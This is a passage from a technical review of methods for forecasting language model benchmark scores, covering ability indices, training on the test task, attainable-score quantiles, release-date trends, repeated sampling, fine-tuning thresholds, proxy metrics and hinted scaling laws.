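Using ability cut the error by a factor of about 2 to 3.5. With dozens of models instead of about five, the apparent jumps also became steep but continuous S-curves. An error of 10 points is still large for someone planning around a single task.

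Researchers can unintentionally adjust a method until it works on their test models. To guard against this, Ruan and colleagues published their fitted curves in May 2024 and checked them on 20 models released by September, including Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained with far more compute than most of the original set. They report that the predictions remained accurate.

They also predicted scores on AgentBench and AgentBoard, two collections of tasks that require a model to take many actions in sequence. They held out the top 10% of models on each. The typical error was about 1.5 points for GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench, and about 6 points for GPT-4 on AgentBoard. These are only three results, two of them for GPT-4. In both fits HumanEval had the largest weight, which suggests that programming skill matters most for these agent tasks.

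Another experiment used GSM8K to study chain-of-thought prompting, in which the examples in the prompt show the reasoning as well as the answer. Ruan and colleagues fitted one curve to scores with the reasoning and one to scores without it. For a model with the ability of a Llama 2 model trained with $10^{23}$ FLOP, the curves give 19% with the reasoning and 7% without. At $10^{24}$ FLOP, they give 64% and 18%. The benefit of a technique grows with the model's ability, so a forecaster can't add a fixed number of points for it.

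In all these tests, the forecaster already knows the target model's scores on standard benchmarks. GPT-4's agent scores, for example, were predicted from results such as its MMLU and HumanEval scores. This is useful when the new test is expensive to run, but forecasting a model that nobody has trained would also require extrapolating the line that relates compute to ability in its family. A new family has no such line until its developer has trained and tested several models. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't carry over directly to pretraining decisions.

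David Owen's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024) addressed the harder problem of predicting BIG-Bench scores from compute. According to Pimpale and colleagues, it found that aggregate performance is predictable but performance on individual tasks is not. The compute column in the table above fits this finding, since every row is a single task. Gadre and colleagues' success in predicting an average over many tasks fits it too.

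### Training on the test task

A measure of ability built from benchmark scores is only as reliable as those scores. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) studies developers' growing habit of preparing models for the kinds of test they will face. A developer might add question-and-answer examples to the pretraining text, or choose the text mixture that gives the best benchmark results. The researchers consider this practice legitimate. It differs from contamination, where the actual test questions end up in the training data.

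They compared 56 pretrained models of 70 million to 70 billion parameters, divided into those trained before and after November 2023. Around that time, technical reports began to describe such practices. They fitted

$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r$$

where $A$ is accuracy, $r$ is the score from guessing, $c_e$ is the point on the log-compute scale at which scores leave the floor, and $N$ is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones. The constant $\theta$ is then the newer models' average lead at equal compute.

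Next, they trained every model on the same practice data. For MMLU, this was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 mathematics examples. As a check, they also trained only older models on practice data and compared them with the same models without this training.

| Difference in accuracy at equal compute, in points | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
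| Newer models over older ones | 7.3 | 19.1 |
| The same, after all models had practice | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Older models with practice over those without | 8.6 | 22.3 |

Practice removed the newer models' lead, and giving it to only some of the older models gave those models a lead of about the same size. Results by question format support the same explanation. On ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, newer models led by 12 and 11 points when they had to pick from a list of options, but by about 1 point at most when the evaluator compared the probabilities of the full answers. The lead on MMLU also almost disappeared with full answers. Newer models had apparently become better at multiple-choice tests without knowing much more. Memorisation of test questions is a less likely explanation, since it should have helped in both formats.

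Differences between families may have the same cause. Qwen1.5, whose pretraining data included instruction examples, beat Llama 2 and Pythia on both benchmarks at equal compute, but the three followed similar trends after fine-tuning on the same task data. GSM8K and MMLU also have the largest weights in the general-ability measure of Ruan and colleagues, so test preparation could explain some of the variation between the lines they fit to each family. It could also explain some of the yearly efficiency gains in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, since the improvement in the best scores for a given compute since November 2023 shrank to about a sixth of its original size after the same fine-tuning.

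Equal scores after practice don't prove that the models were equally capable before it. Practice might teach older models a narrow version of a skill that newer models had learned more generally. The study also predates most reasoning models, and its largest models were trained with about $10^{24}$ to $10^{25}$ FLOP.

A developer with a ladder of models can also use fine-tuning on task data to make benchmark scores easier to predict. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest fine-tuning every model on the same task data before fitting a scaling law. After fine-tuning on 64,000 examples, older models began to score above chance on MMLU at $5.6 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP instead of $1.3 \times 10^{22}$, and the $R^2$ of a linear fit of accuracy to log compute rose from 0.63 to 0.95. The resulting forecast is for a model with that fine-tuning, which may not be the model the developer plans to release.

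### The best attainable score

Post-trained models with the same pretraining compute can have very different scores. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* therefore estimates the 0.98 quantile, the score that 98% of models with a given amount of pretraining compute do not exceed. The researchers don't use the maximum because a single odd result could determine it.

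They fit a sigmoid in the logarithm of compute with a lopsided penalty. If a model scores $u$ above the curve, the penalty is $0.98u$, and if it scores $u$ below, the penalty is only $0.02u$. A model above the curve thus costs 49 times as much as one the same distance below, which pushes the curve up until only about 2% of models remain above it. (The actual fit uses a slightly smoothed version.)

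The data cover about 5,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models with downloadable weights, and about 2,400 more that the researchers tested themselves, with releases up to March 2026. To check whether the curves hold over time, the researchers divided the leaderboard models into four periods ending in March 2025, fitted a curve to each period and tested it on the next.

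| Benchmark | What it tests | Attainable at $10^{24}$ FLOP | Stable between periods? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 83% | Mostly |
| BBH | Hard BIG-Bench tasks | 70% | Yes |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge | 56% | Yes |
| MATH Level 5 | Competition mathematics | 54% | No |
| MuSR | Multistep reasoning | 54% | Yes |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42% | Yes |

On the four stable benchmarks, the share of newer models at or below the old curve was within 2 points of the intended 98%. At most about 4% of newer models therefore scored above the curve, though this measure doesn't show by how much. Across all six benchmarks, the share was off by an average of 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a constant that ignored compute. Using compute therefore helped by this measure, but not by much.

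The researchers tested each curve only at levels of compute that both periods covered, so the extrapolation factor was 1. Stability between periods doesn't establish that the curve would hold for a model with ten times more compute than any in the fit. The later periods were also only three months long. The 2,400 additional models provide a longer test, and the old curves remained above nearly all of those models' best scores except in mathematics.

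In a separate fit by model size and release date, the attainable score for a 13-billion-parameter model on MATH Level 5 rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro it rose from 15% to 52%, and larger models kept a clear advantage. A plausible reason for the difference is that post-training can teach a small model to reason through a mathematics problem but can't easily give it the knowledge that a larger model picks up in pretraining. Because attainable mathematics scores changed so much over time, any estimate of them needs a date as well as a compute budget.

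### Release date in place of compute

Developers can still use compute to forecast scores for their own models, and outsiders can do so for open models whose size and training data are public. Forecasting is much harder for outsiders when the model is a new commercial one. Pimpale and colleagues note that by early 2025, developers no longer published training compute for most frontier models, the most capable ones. The usual estimate, $6ND$, also leaves out reinforcement learning after pretraining. It misses the compute behind distillation too, in which a model learns from another model's output, so *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excludes distilled models.

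Pimpale and colleagues, some of them at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, tried predicting from release date instead. They compared six methods on 38 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, repeatedly fitting each method to older models and predicting the best score in the next group. Some methods predicted the score directly with a sigmoid. Others used a straight line to predict an intermediate measure of ability, then converted it to a score. That measure was either the first principal component or an Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The table gives the typical error in percentage points.

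| Intermediate measure | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| First principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Date predicts scores only because developers use more compute and better methods every year, and a linear fit on date captures both. The fit therefore can't be used to predict how a model trained with half the usual compute would score. Few models are at the frontier at any time, and some test windows were only two months long, so the ranking of the six methods is uncertain.

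The researchers forecast agent benchmark scores from release date and Elo because both were public for nearly every frontier model. In February 2025 they published forecasts for January 2026. The "low" forecast is for models run in the researchers' own simple scaffold, and the "high" forecast is for the best published results.

| Benchmark | Low | High | Date of reaching the threshold (95% interval) |
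|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 90% in March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 55% | 66% | 90% in December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |
| RE-Bench (AI research, expert = 1) | 0.73 | – | 1 in December 2026 (August 2025 to May 2033) |

The dates for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench are from the high forecast. With the simple scaffold, the forecast date for reaching 90% on SWE-bench Verified was almost two years later, in January 2028. A published score is therefore a fair test of a forecast only if both use the same scaffold. The researchers also warned that their forecasts might be too cautious, because almost all their data came from models that didn't use extended reasoning.

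The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) can be used to check the first step, in which ability rises linearly with release date. The highest ECI rose 12 points in a year, from 142.7 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 to 155.1 for GPT-5.2 Pro. Epoch AI puts the trend since September 2024 at 14 points a year, so progress through 2025 was close to linear on this measure. This doesn't test the second step, which predicts an agent's score from a rating.

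Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. It plots the trend against release date, so forecasters can extend it without knowing a model's compute, but the trend can change when training methods do. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that the frontier rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards, with the change coming roughly when reasoning models appeared. A forecaster who extended the older rate from Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have predicted about 146 for June 2026. Claude Fable 5, released that month, scored 162.5, nearly 17 points higher, which is more than a year of progress at the newer rate. Models without extended reasoning have improved by only 6 points a year.

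The newest values may be above even the faster trend. Globaia, a dashboard that uses Epoch's data, put the frontier at 174 in November 2026. Extending the line from Claude Fable 5 at 14 points a year gives about 168. Part of the gap could come from revisions to the index, because GPT-4 scores 122 on Globaia and 126 in Epoch's own table of frontier models.

An overall index also can't predict every individual benchmark, however accurate its trend. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* lists scores for two competitors of Claude Fable 5.2. On FrontierSWE v2, a programming test, GPT-6 Astra scored 65.5% and Gemini 4 Carbon 61.2%. On AutomationBench, which tests business workflows, Gemini 4 Carbon led 53.9% to 41.4%. If scores on both tests rose with a single ability, the same model would be ahead on both.

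## Getting a signal from models that fail the test

Scores at the floor fit almost any curve. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and a floor of zero, and the largest model a forecaster can train uses $10^{20}$ FLOP. One S-shaped curve gives that model 0.1%, or one correct answer, and rises to 97% at $10^{23}$ FLOP. A flatter curve also gives it 0.1% but reaches only 6% at $10^{23}$ FLOP. Under either curve, a model trained with $10^{19}$ FLOP would probably get nothing right, so the forecaster can't use its score to tell which curve is correct.

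Marin avoided this problem in its Delphi forecasts by using stronger outside models for the accuracy fit. A developer who expects to train the strongest model yet has no stronger outside models to use. Researchers have tried four other ways to learn something from models that fail the test.

| Remedy | What it forecasts | Main cost | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | The score, or pass@k | Up to 100,000 answers per question | Rare successes follow the same trend as common ones |
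| Fine-tuning | The loss at which scores leave the floor | Task examples and many short training runs | The effect of using fewer examples continues down to a handful |
| Proxy metrics | A ranking, or a score after a second fit | Expert solutions | Models that predict an expert's solution better also solve more problems |
| Hints | The score | Worked solutions, sometimes a stronger model, and many answers | A hint is worth a fixed multiple of compute |

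### Sampling until an answer is right

A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts will almost certainly fail a test that allows one attempt. Hu, Liu and colleagues measure such small chances with a procedure called PassUntil (*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, 2023). The model keeps answering a question until $r$ answers have passed, where $r$ is 1 or 2. If that takes $K$ attempts, the estimated chance of success is $r/K$. They stop at about 100,000 attempts if the model still hasn't succeeded. A model that reached that limit on all 164 HumanEval problems would write about 16 million programs, though many problems need far fewer attempts.

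An estimate based on one success is too high on average. If the true chance of success is $p$, then $1/K$ averages $-p\ln p/(1-p)$, which is 4.7% when $p$ is 1% and 0.09% when $p$ is 0.01%. The overestimate is proportionally largest for the weakest models, which flattens the curve. With two successes, $2/K$ averages about twice the true value when $p$ is small. Using $(r-1)/(K-1)$ instead removes the bias.

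To extrapolate, Hu and colleagues use nearly the same formula as Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo used to explain sudden jumps:

$$p = \exp\left(-cN^{-\alpha}\right)$$

The constant $c$ now includes the length of the answer. If the formula holds, $\log(-\log p)$ is a straight line in $\log N$. The formula assumes that the probability of every token in the answer approaches 1 as models get stronger, and that the loss on every token falls at the same rate.

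They trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, one on code and the other on code mixed with general text. They predicted the largest model's results from those of models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. The table compares two ways of fitting the curves. In Date Understanding, the model has to work out a date, and in Emoji Movie, it has to name a film from a row of emojis.

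| | HumanEval, code series | HumanEval, mixed series | Date Understanding | Emoji Movie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | 5.99% | 4.28% | 0.346% | 0.261% |
| One curve for the whole test | 6.55% | 5.19% | 0.377% | 0.238% |
| One curve per question | 5.99% | 4.40% | 0.352% | 0.311% |

The main result Hu and colleagues present is a forecast for the code series that was off by only 0.05% of the true value. Some of that precision must be luck, since the estimate for each question rests on one or two successes, and the same method's forecast for Emoji Movie was 19% too high. The extrapolation was also short. Each model was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, so compute grew with the square of model size, and the target model used only about 2.6 times the compute of the next-largest model.

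Fitting one curve per question prevents easy questions from hiding progress on hard ones. But the small models never solved some questions, so there were no successes to fit a curve to. For those questions, the researchers extrapolated the loss on the reference answer and converted it into a chance of success, using the relation between the two that they had found on easier questions.

The formula failed on other tasks. In a set of eight BIG-Bench tasks where models had to continue deliberately odd patterns, performance on five improved faster and faster as models grew, even on the $\log(-\log p)$ scale. A straight line fitted to small models would have underestimated the performance of larger ones. On the other three tasks, one or two of the smallest models had no successes even with 100,000 attempts per question.

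Long chains of reasoning can't explain this acceleration if each step follows the formula. The steps that improve quickly soon stop mattering, and the slowest ones then limit the score, so progress on this scale slows down. Hu and colleagues suggest instead that a model may have several internal routes to an answer. A route that is useless in small models but improves quickly would eventually become the main one, and this couldn't be predicted from the small models' scores. A curve with two such routes fits the data better, but it has more constants to adjust, and Hu and colleagues call their test of the idea superficial.

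### Forecasting pass@k

The number of attempts can also be part of the score. In his 2025 paper on generative evaluations, Schaeffer fits a law to pass@k:

$$-\ln(\text{pass@}k) = E_k + \frac{A_k}{C^{\alpha_k}}$$

Each $k$ has its own three constants. The data come from checkpoints of the Pythia models, tested on 128 problems from GSM8K and 128 from MATH.

Allowing more attempts makes the curve steeper. On GSM8K, $\alpha_k$ rose from 0.12 with one attempt to 0.38 with 10,000, so ten times the compute removes 58% of the reducible part instead of 24%. The constant $E_k$ fell from about 2 to zero by around 100 attempts. On MATH it was still 0.45 at 10,000 attempts, which limits the pass rate to at most 64%.

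With one attempt, an $E_k$ of 2 would mean that no amount of compute could raise the GSM8K score above $e^{-2}$, or 14%. A version of the law that uses parameters and tokens instead of compute gives an $E_k$ of 3.87, which lowers the limit to 2%. Many later models have scored far higher, so these limits apply at most to Pythia's training recipe. They may simply result from fitting a curve to models that hardly ever succeed.

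The backtest's target was the largest Pythia model, trained with $2.2 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. For one attempt or 100, the compute law gave reliable forecasts only if the fit included models within a factor of about 100 of the target's compute. For 10,000 attempts, that factor was about 30. With one attempt, the error levelled off at roughly 10% of $-\ln(\text{pass@}k)$. If the true score were 2%, an error of that size would give a forecast of 1.4% or 3.0%.

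The law based on the probability of a reference solution had much more stable constants. On GSM8K they barely changed when Schaeffer fitted them to models with 100,000 times less compute than the target, but on MATH the exponent was stable only for models within a factor of about 100 of the target's compute. A forecaster would still have to extrapolate the large model's probability for the reference solution, because the formula takes that as its input.

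A large $k$ also gives more credit for lucky guesses. GSM8K answers are numbers, so a model that writes 10,000 plausible numbers will sometimes reach the right one through faulty reasoning. Hu and colleagues had the same problem with Emoji Movie, so they removed films whose titles are common words, such as "it". Their method doesn't work on multiple-choice tests, because a model can soon guess the correct answer. Even a good forecast of pass@10,000 is of little use to someone who will ask the model only once.

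### Fine-tuning models to find the threshold

Fine-tuning on examples of a task lets weaker models leave the floor. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used this to put models on an equal footing. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, use it to predict when models will start to succeed without fine-tuning, given only a few examples in the prompt. They fine-tune weak models on different amounts of task data and fit

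$$\text{score} = B + A\max\left(L^*(m)-L,\;0\right), \qquad L^*(m) = a(\log m)^{\alpha} + c$$

Here $L$ is the model's pretraining loss, $B$ is the floor, and $m$ is the number of fine-tuning examples. $L^*(m)$ is the loss at which scores start to rise. Fine-tuning on more examples raises this threshold, so weaker models can reach it. To forecast the result without fine-tuning, the researchers set $m$ to the number of examples in the prompt.

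They tested the method on OpenLLaMA, a public family of models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. The four benchmarks were MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA, which tests whether a model can tell if a sentence is grammatical. Without fine-tuning, the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints scored at or very close to the floor on all four, while the larger models rose above it before the end of training. They predicted each threshold to within 0.1 nats using only the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints.

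They then removed the better checkpoints from the fit to see how early the method still worked. On MMLU it worked with 4.3 times less compute than the first model to score above the floor, and on GSM8K with 3.9 times less, although one prediction in between failed. The factors were only 2.3 on CoLA and 1.9 on CommonsenseQA.

The 0.1-nat tolerance is generous compared with these factors. Under the Chinchilla formula, with constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, a model trained efficiently with $10^{22}$ FLOP would need about eight times as much compute to reduce its loss by 0.1 nats. A prediction could therefore count as a success even if it missed the compute threshold by more than a factor of four. Many of the predictions were off by much less than 0.1 nats, but a forecaster wouldn't know that in advance.

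Snell and colleagues also tried APPS, a harder test made up of programming problems. The LLaMA 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters solved between 0.04% and 0.16% of them. After fine-tuning all three, they predicted that LLaMA 2 scores would start to rise above near zero at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Meta never released a LLaMA 2 model of that size, so nobody can check the forecast.

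The method worked in a small test of choosing training data. OpenLLaMA has two versions trained on different text. Using only the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints, the researchers correctly predicted that the second version would start scoring above chance on MMLU at a higher loss than the first. Comparing datasets this way requires less precision than forecasting compute, because only the order matters.

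Fine-tuning requires training examples that resemble the test, and some tests don't provide any. MMLU has no training set, so the researchers trained on its test questions and scored the models on its validation questions. The smallest training sets, often a few hundred examples, were the most useful because fine-tuning on them was closest to prompting. Fine-tuned models also learned shortcuts, such as which answers are common. On GSM8K, always giving the most common answer in the training set scores 2.6%, so the researchers set a higher floor for fine-tuned models.

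They don't know why fine-tuning moves the threshold. It might bring out an ability the model already has, or speed up the learning of a new one. They also suspect it will help less on agent tasks, which combine many skills. Even where the method works, it predicts only when scores will begin to rise, but a developer planning a much larger model needs to know how far they will rise.

### Measuring how well a model follows an expert

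A model that can't solve a problem may still recognise a good solution, so researchers can give a small model an expert's solution and measure how well it predicts each token. This takes much less compute than repeated sampling because the model doesn't generate any text. Magnusson and colleagues had already ranked training data this way using the probability of short correct answers. Solutions to reasoning problems are longer, and most of their tokens, such as connecting words, are weak evidence of whether the model could have found the solution.

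*Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (Koh, Suk and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives some tokens more weight than others. Its method, rBridge, takes a reasoning trace written by a strong model and weights the small model's loss on each token by the probability the strong model gave that token. The paper reports that rBridge predicts better than the ordinary scores of proxy models 7 to 13 times larger, and that a relation fitted on one training dataset carries over to others.

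Calculating the weights requires the strong model's probabilities, which companies often don't publish. The method in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) needs only the expert's text, so the expert can be a person or a commercial model. It calculates ten statistics for each token, such as whether the expert's token was among the model's five most likely, and averages each statistic across tokens with eight different weightings, giving 80 proxy metrics.

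They first used the metrics to rank 18 reasoning models on six hard tests of mathematics, science, programming and general knowledge. They chose and combined the metrics using real scores on four of the tests, then predicted how the models would rank on the other two. The predicted rankings had an average Spearman correlation of 0.81 with the true rankings, compared with 0.36 for the loss on web text and 0.33 for rBridge. The best single metric reached only 0.54, so a forecaster needs real scores on similar tests to learn which metrics to combine.

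To test methods for choosing training data, they used the 25 text collections of Magnusson and colleagues. One metric ranked over 85% of pairs correctly using a hundred-thousandth of the target model's compute. Ranking by the small models' accuracy needed about 10,000 times more compute to do as well. That metric was the best of 80 and was apparently chosen on the same comparison, so a developer who had to choose one beforehand might do worse.

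Patel and colleagues also forecast scores within a single OLMo 3 7B training run. They related each predictor to accuracy over the first 80,000 steps, then predicted accuracy at step 1.4 million, after 18 times as much training. The table gives the errors in percentage points.

| Benchmark | From a proxy metric | From general loss | From compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.3 | 9.4 | 10.5 |
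| MMLU | 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.4 | 2.3 | 12.9 |
| ARC Easy | 4.9 | 0.1 | 3.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 6.9 | 8.6 | 0.0 |
| Average of all ten benchmarks | 2.4 | 5.9 | 5.5 |

The proxy had the smallest average error and was the best predictor on five of the ten benchmarks. The researchers describe it as comparable to the others on the remaining five, but it was several points worse than the best predictor on ARC Easy and OpenBookQA. They also appear to have used the proxy's value at the final checkpoint, which a forecaster would have to predict. In a separate experiment, they extrapolated the proxies to about four times the compute, and the average error was 3% of the range each proxy had covered during training.

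These forecasts don't solve the problem of scores at the floor, because the ten benchmarks are ordinary multiple-choice tests. On hard reasoning tests, the researchers have shown only that proxies can rank finished models and follow a smooth curve during training. They acknowledge that they haven't forecast accuracy on those tests or used the proxies to choose training data for them.

### Giving the model part of the solution

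Researchers can also give a model part of a solution and see whether it can finish. In *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026), Suze van Adrichem and other Stanford researchers turn a test into a series of easier versions. Each version has a hint level $H$, where $H = 0$ is the original test. They give hints in three ways.

- **Truncation** puts the first part of a worked solution in the prompt. At $H = 0.3$, the model sees the first 30%.
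- **Masking** hides randomly chosen words throughout the solution. At $H = 0.3$, the model sees 30% of the words.
- **Logit mixing** lets a stronger model, the teacher, influence each token as the weaker model writes.

For truncation and masking, they remove the final answer from the solution so that the model can't just copy it.

Logits are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. In logit mixing, the combined score of each possible next token is

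$$s = z_{\text{model}} + H\,z_{\text{teacher}}$$

Adding logits is equivalent to multiplying the model's probability for the token by the teacher's probability raised to the power $H$, then rescaling. Suppose the model gives the right token a probability of 0.1 and a wrong one 0.4, while the teacher gives them 0.9 and 0.05. At $H = 0$ the wrong token is four times as likely as the right one. At $H = 0.5$ they are about equally likely, and at $H = 1$ the right token is 4.5 times as likely. The actual procedure also sharpens the probabilities before choosing a token. The hint level can go above 1, and at very high levels the teacher's probabilities determine which token is chosen.

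The researchers then fit one curve to all the models and hint levels together. With $x$ for the base-10 logarithm of compute, it is

$$\text{score}(x,H) = \max\Big(F,\; b+(A-b)\,\sigma(\beta_1 x+\beta_2 H+\beta_3)\Big)$$

where $\sigma$ is a sigmoid, $A$ is the highest possible score, $b$ is the lower end of the sigmoid, and $F$ is the floor. To forecast the original test, they put in the planned model's compute and set $H$ to zero.

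Compute and hints enter the sigmoid as a weighted sum, so a given increase in $H$ has the same effect as multiplying compute by a fixed factor. If $\beta_1$ were 2 and $\beta_2$ were 8, for example, raising $H$ by 0.25 would have the same effect as using ten times the compute. A model trained with $10^{20}$ FLOP would then score the same at $H = 0.5$ as a model trained with $10^{22}$ FLOP would score without hints. Small models all score near the floor on the original test, so we can use their hinted scores instead to estimate how quickly performance rises with compute.

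This exchange rate is only approximately constant. Weak models may be unable to use a hint that would help a stronger one. On GSM8K, Delphi models below $10^{22}$ FLOP scored at most 12% with truncation, even when the prompt contained the whole solution except the answer. Logit mixing helps weak models more because it changes their tokens directly. The joint curve missed the measured scores by an average of 1.7 points with logit mixing, 3.1 with masking and 3.3 with truncation.

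### The forecast for the largest Delphi model

The main test uses the Delphi ladder and 256 problems from GSM8K. Without hints, every model trained with less than $10^{22}$ FLOP scores between 0.5% and 2%, and the largest, trained with $10^{23}$ FLOP, scores 25.9%. The teacher is Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small model from Meta, which is given the worked solution in its prompt.

The hinted law, fitted to models of at most $10^{20}$ FLOP, predicted the largest model's score to within 3 points, at an extrapolation factor of 1,000. A standard sigmoid fitted to the same models' scores without hints gave a prediction 13 points too low. After models of up to $10^{22}$ FLOP were added, the standard fit's prediction was still 12 points too low.

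The standard fit can also predict scores that are far too high. It overshot when the researchers used only the three smallest compute budgets. Near the floor, chance differences of about a percentage point determine the slope. If scores rose from 0.5% to 2% over the first tenfold increase in compute, a sigmoid through those two points would reach 58% after three more tenfold increases. If both models scored 1%, the curve would stay at 1%.

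The hinted forecasts varied much less. Across nine choices of which models to include, the average error was 3.3 points. The largest error was 6.6 points, when the biggest model in the fit had 0.03% of the target's compute. But this accuracy depended on extra models the researchers trained so that every budget below the largest had three, with different random seeds. The original ladder had one model at most budgets, and with only the original models the average error was 10.2 points. Hints therefore don't remove the noise from training, and a developer has to pay for repeated runs as well as for the tests.

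The testing is also substantial. For masking alone, the researchers collected almost 300,000 answers at each compute budget below the largest, though each answer took little compute because the models were small.

They also tested families of post-trained models from Alibaba and Google, using parameter count in place of compute. The benchmarks were AIME, a mathematics competition with whole-number answers, and Humanity's Last Exam, which has very hard questions from many subjects. Across these families and Delphi, the median error was 4.3 points with hints and 21 without. The most extreme case was Qwen2.5 on AIME. The standard fit to the two smallest models predicted almost 100% for the 32-billion-parameter model, which actually scored 12%. The hinted forecast was off by 3 points.

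For most of these results, the researchers averaged the forecasts from masking and truncation. The average beat the standard fit in 17 of 19 comparisons. But in long extrapolations on Delphi, the forecasts from masking alone were well below the true score and those from truncation alone were well above it. The average was good because the two errors roughly cancelled, which might not happen on another ladder. The main comparisons also exclude cases where every model in a family already scored above zero, so the results apply to models near the floor rather than to forecasting in general.

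### When a hint is informative

Making a test easier doesn't necessarily improve a forecast. Suppose the evaluator simply gives the model credit for the right answer with probability $H$. Its score is then

$$H + (1-H)\times\text{original score}$$

*Hinted Scaling Laws* proves that if a model's hinted score depends only on its original score, all models that score zero on the original test get the same score at any given hint level. The easier versions then can't show which model is closer to success. When the researchers tried this approach, the forecasts were very poor. A useful hint has to leave part of the problem for the model to solve.

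Repeated sampling can also be seen as a hint, because more attempts make the test easier. The researchers fitted their joint curve to pass@k with $H = \log_2 k$, so each unit of $H$ doubles the number of attempts. The forecasts were generally better than the standard fit's but worse than the average of masking and truncation. The researchers also tried the usual two-step method on Delphi, using bits per byte but no outside models for the accuracy fit. It predicted a score close to zero and missed by 16 to 24 points.

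Hints require correct worked solutions, which are hard to get for the most difficult questions. The researchers used strong commercial models to solve the problems from AIME and Humanity's Last Exam. They kept only 176 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, partly because they needed a correct solution to each. People would have to write the solutions to questions that no existing model can solve.

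Logit mixing also needs a teacher that is better at the task and, in the version tested, uses the same tokenizer. Delphi had a suitable teacher, but for most post-trained families the researchers had to use a large model from the same family. With such a teacher on Qwen2.5, small models scored higher than large ones at intermediate hint levels. Small models spread their probability more evenly, so the teacher's logits could more easily change which token ranked highest. At $H = 1$, when the two models' top tokens differed, the teacher's token ranked highest after mixing 51% of the time with the 0.5-billion-parameter model and 37% with the 7-billion-parameter one. Putting the two models' logits on the same scale mostly corrected this problem and reduced the forecast error from 6.4 points to 4.8.

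Delphi is the only family in the study that was built as a ladder with one training recipe, and it has only one model at $10^{23}$ FLOP. The other families have five or six models each, and their training can differ in ways that parameter counts don't show. The researchers say they can't tell how much of the error comes from their method and how much from the models.

### Ranking models that almost always fail

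Hints can also show which of several failing models is best, and this takes fewer answers than forecasting does. The researchers chose seven models that scored between 0.06% and 0.81% on AIME, and seven that scored between 1.7% and 3.0% on Humanity's Last Exam. To establish the true ranking, they collected over 4,000 answers per problem from each model on AIME and over 1,000 on Humanity's Last Exam.

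With one answer per problem, truncation raised the Kendall correlation with the true order by 0.33 on AIME and 0.27 on the exam. Matching that correlation without hints took five or six answers per problem from each model. The researchers give the hinted result less weight as the number of answers grows, because hints can change the order slightly and more answers don't correct that.

They also ranked the models by log loss on the worked solutions, the simplest kind of proxy metric. On AIME the correlation was 0.33, about the same as two answers per problem would give. On Humanity's Last Exam it was −0.05, slightly worse than ordering the models at random. These results are a reason not to use log loss to compare models from different families near the floor. Patel and colleagues had already found that general loss and rBridge rank such models poorly, but this test didn't include their combined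 metrics.

The true order on the exam may itself be a poor measure of ability. It places the Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters (2.6%) above the one with 32 billion (2.4%). The order also depends on the number of attempts. The ranking by average score has a correlation of 0.62 with the ranking by pass@5, but only 0.05 with the ranking by pass@50.

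## Choosing and building evaluations that scale smoothly

Hints, repeated sampling and two-step fits are ways to forecast scores on benchmarks that weren't designed for forecasting. Researchers can also change the test, choosing questions, formats and scoring methods that yield results that follow smooth curves as compute grows. Schaeffer and colleagues call for such "scaling-predictable evaluations", closely tied to how people use the models.

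### The case for predictable tests

Before a large model exists, developers must decide what to train it on, whether the run is worth its cost and which safeguards to prepare. *Hinted Scaling Laws* suggests that accuracy forecasts could help safety teams anticipate the scale at which models acquire dangerous capabilities. Ordinary benchmarks are a poor basis for these decisions because forecasts for a single task often miss by several points. Many of these errors come from flaws in the test's design, so scores on a test without those flaws should be easier to forecast.

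Predictability alone doesn't make a forecast worth having, since pretraining loss is very predictable too. A better test needs the properties in the table and must still reflect a useful ability.

| Cause of a poor forecast | Property that helps |
|---|---|
| All-or-nothing scoring hides partial progress | A continuous score, such as the pass rate over many answers |
| Probability shifts among a few wrong choices | A score that depends little on any particular wrong answer |
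| Most questions become solvable at about the same scale | Difficulty spread over a wide range |
| Chance errors tilt the fitted curve | Enough questions, and a high signal-to-noise ratio |
| Small models score at the floor | Some questions that small models can solve |
| Strong models all score near 100% | Some questions that no current model can solve |

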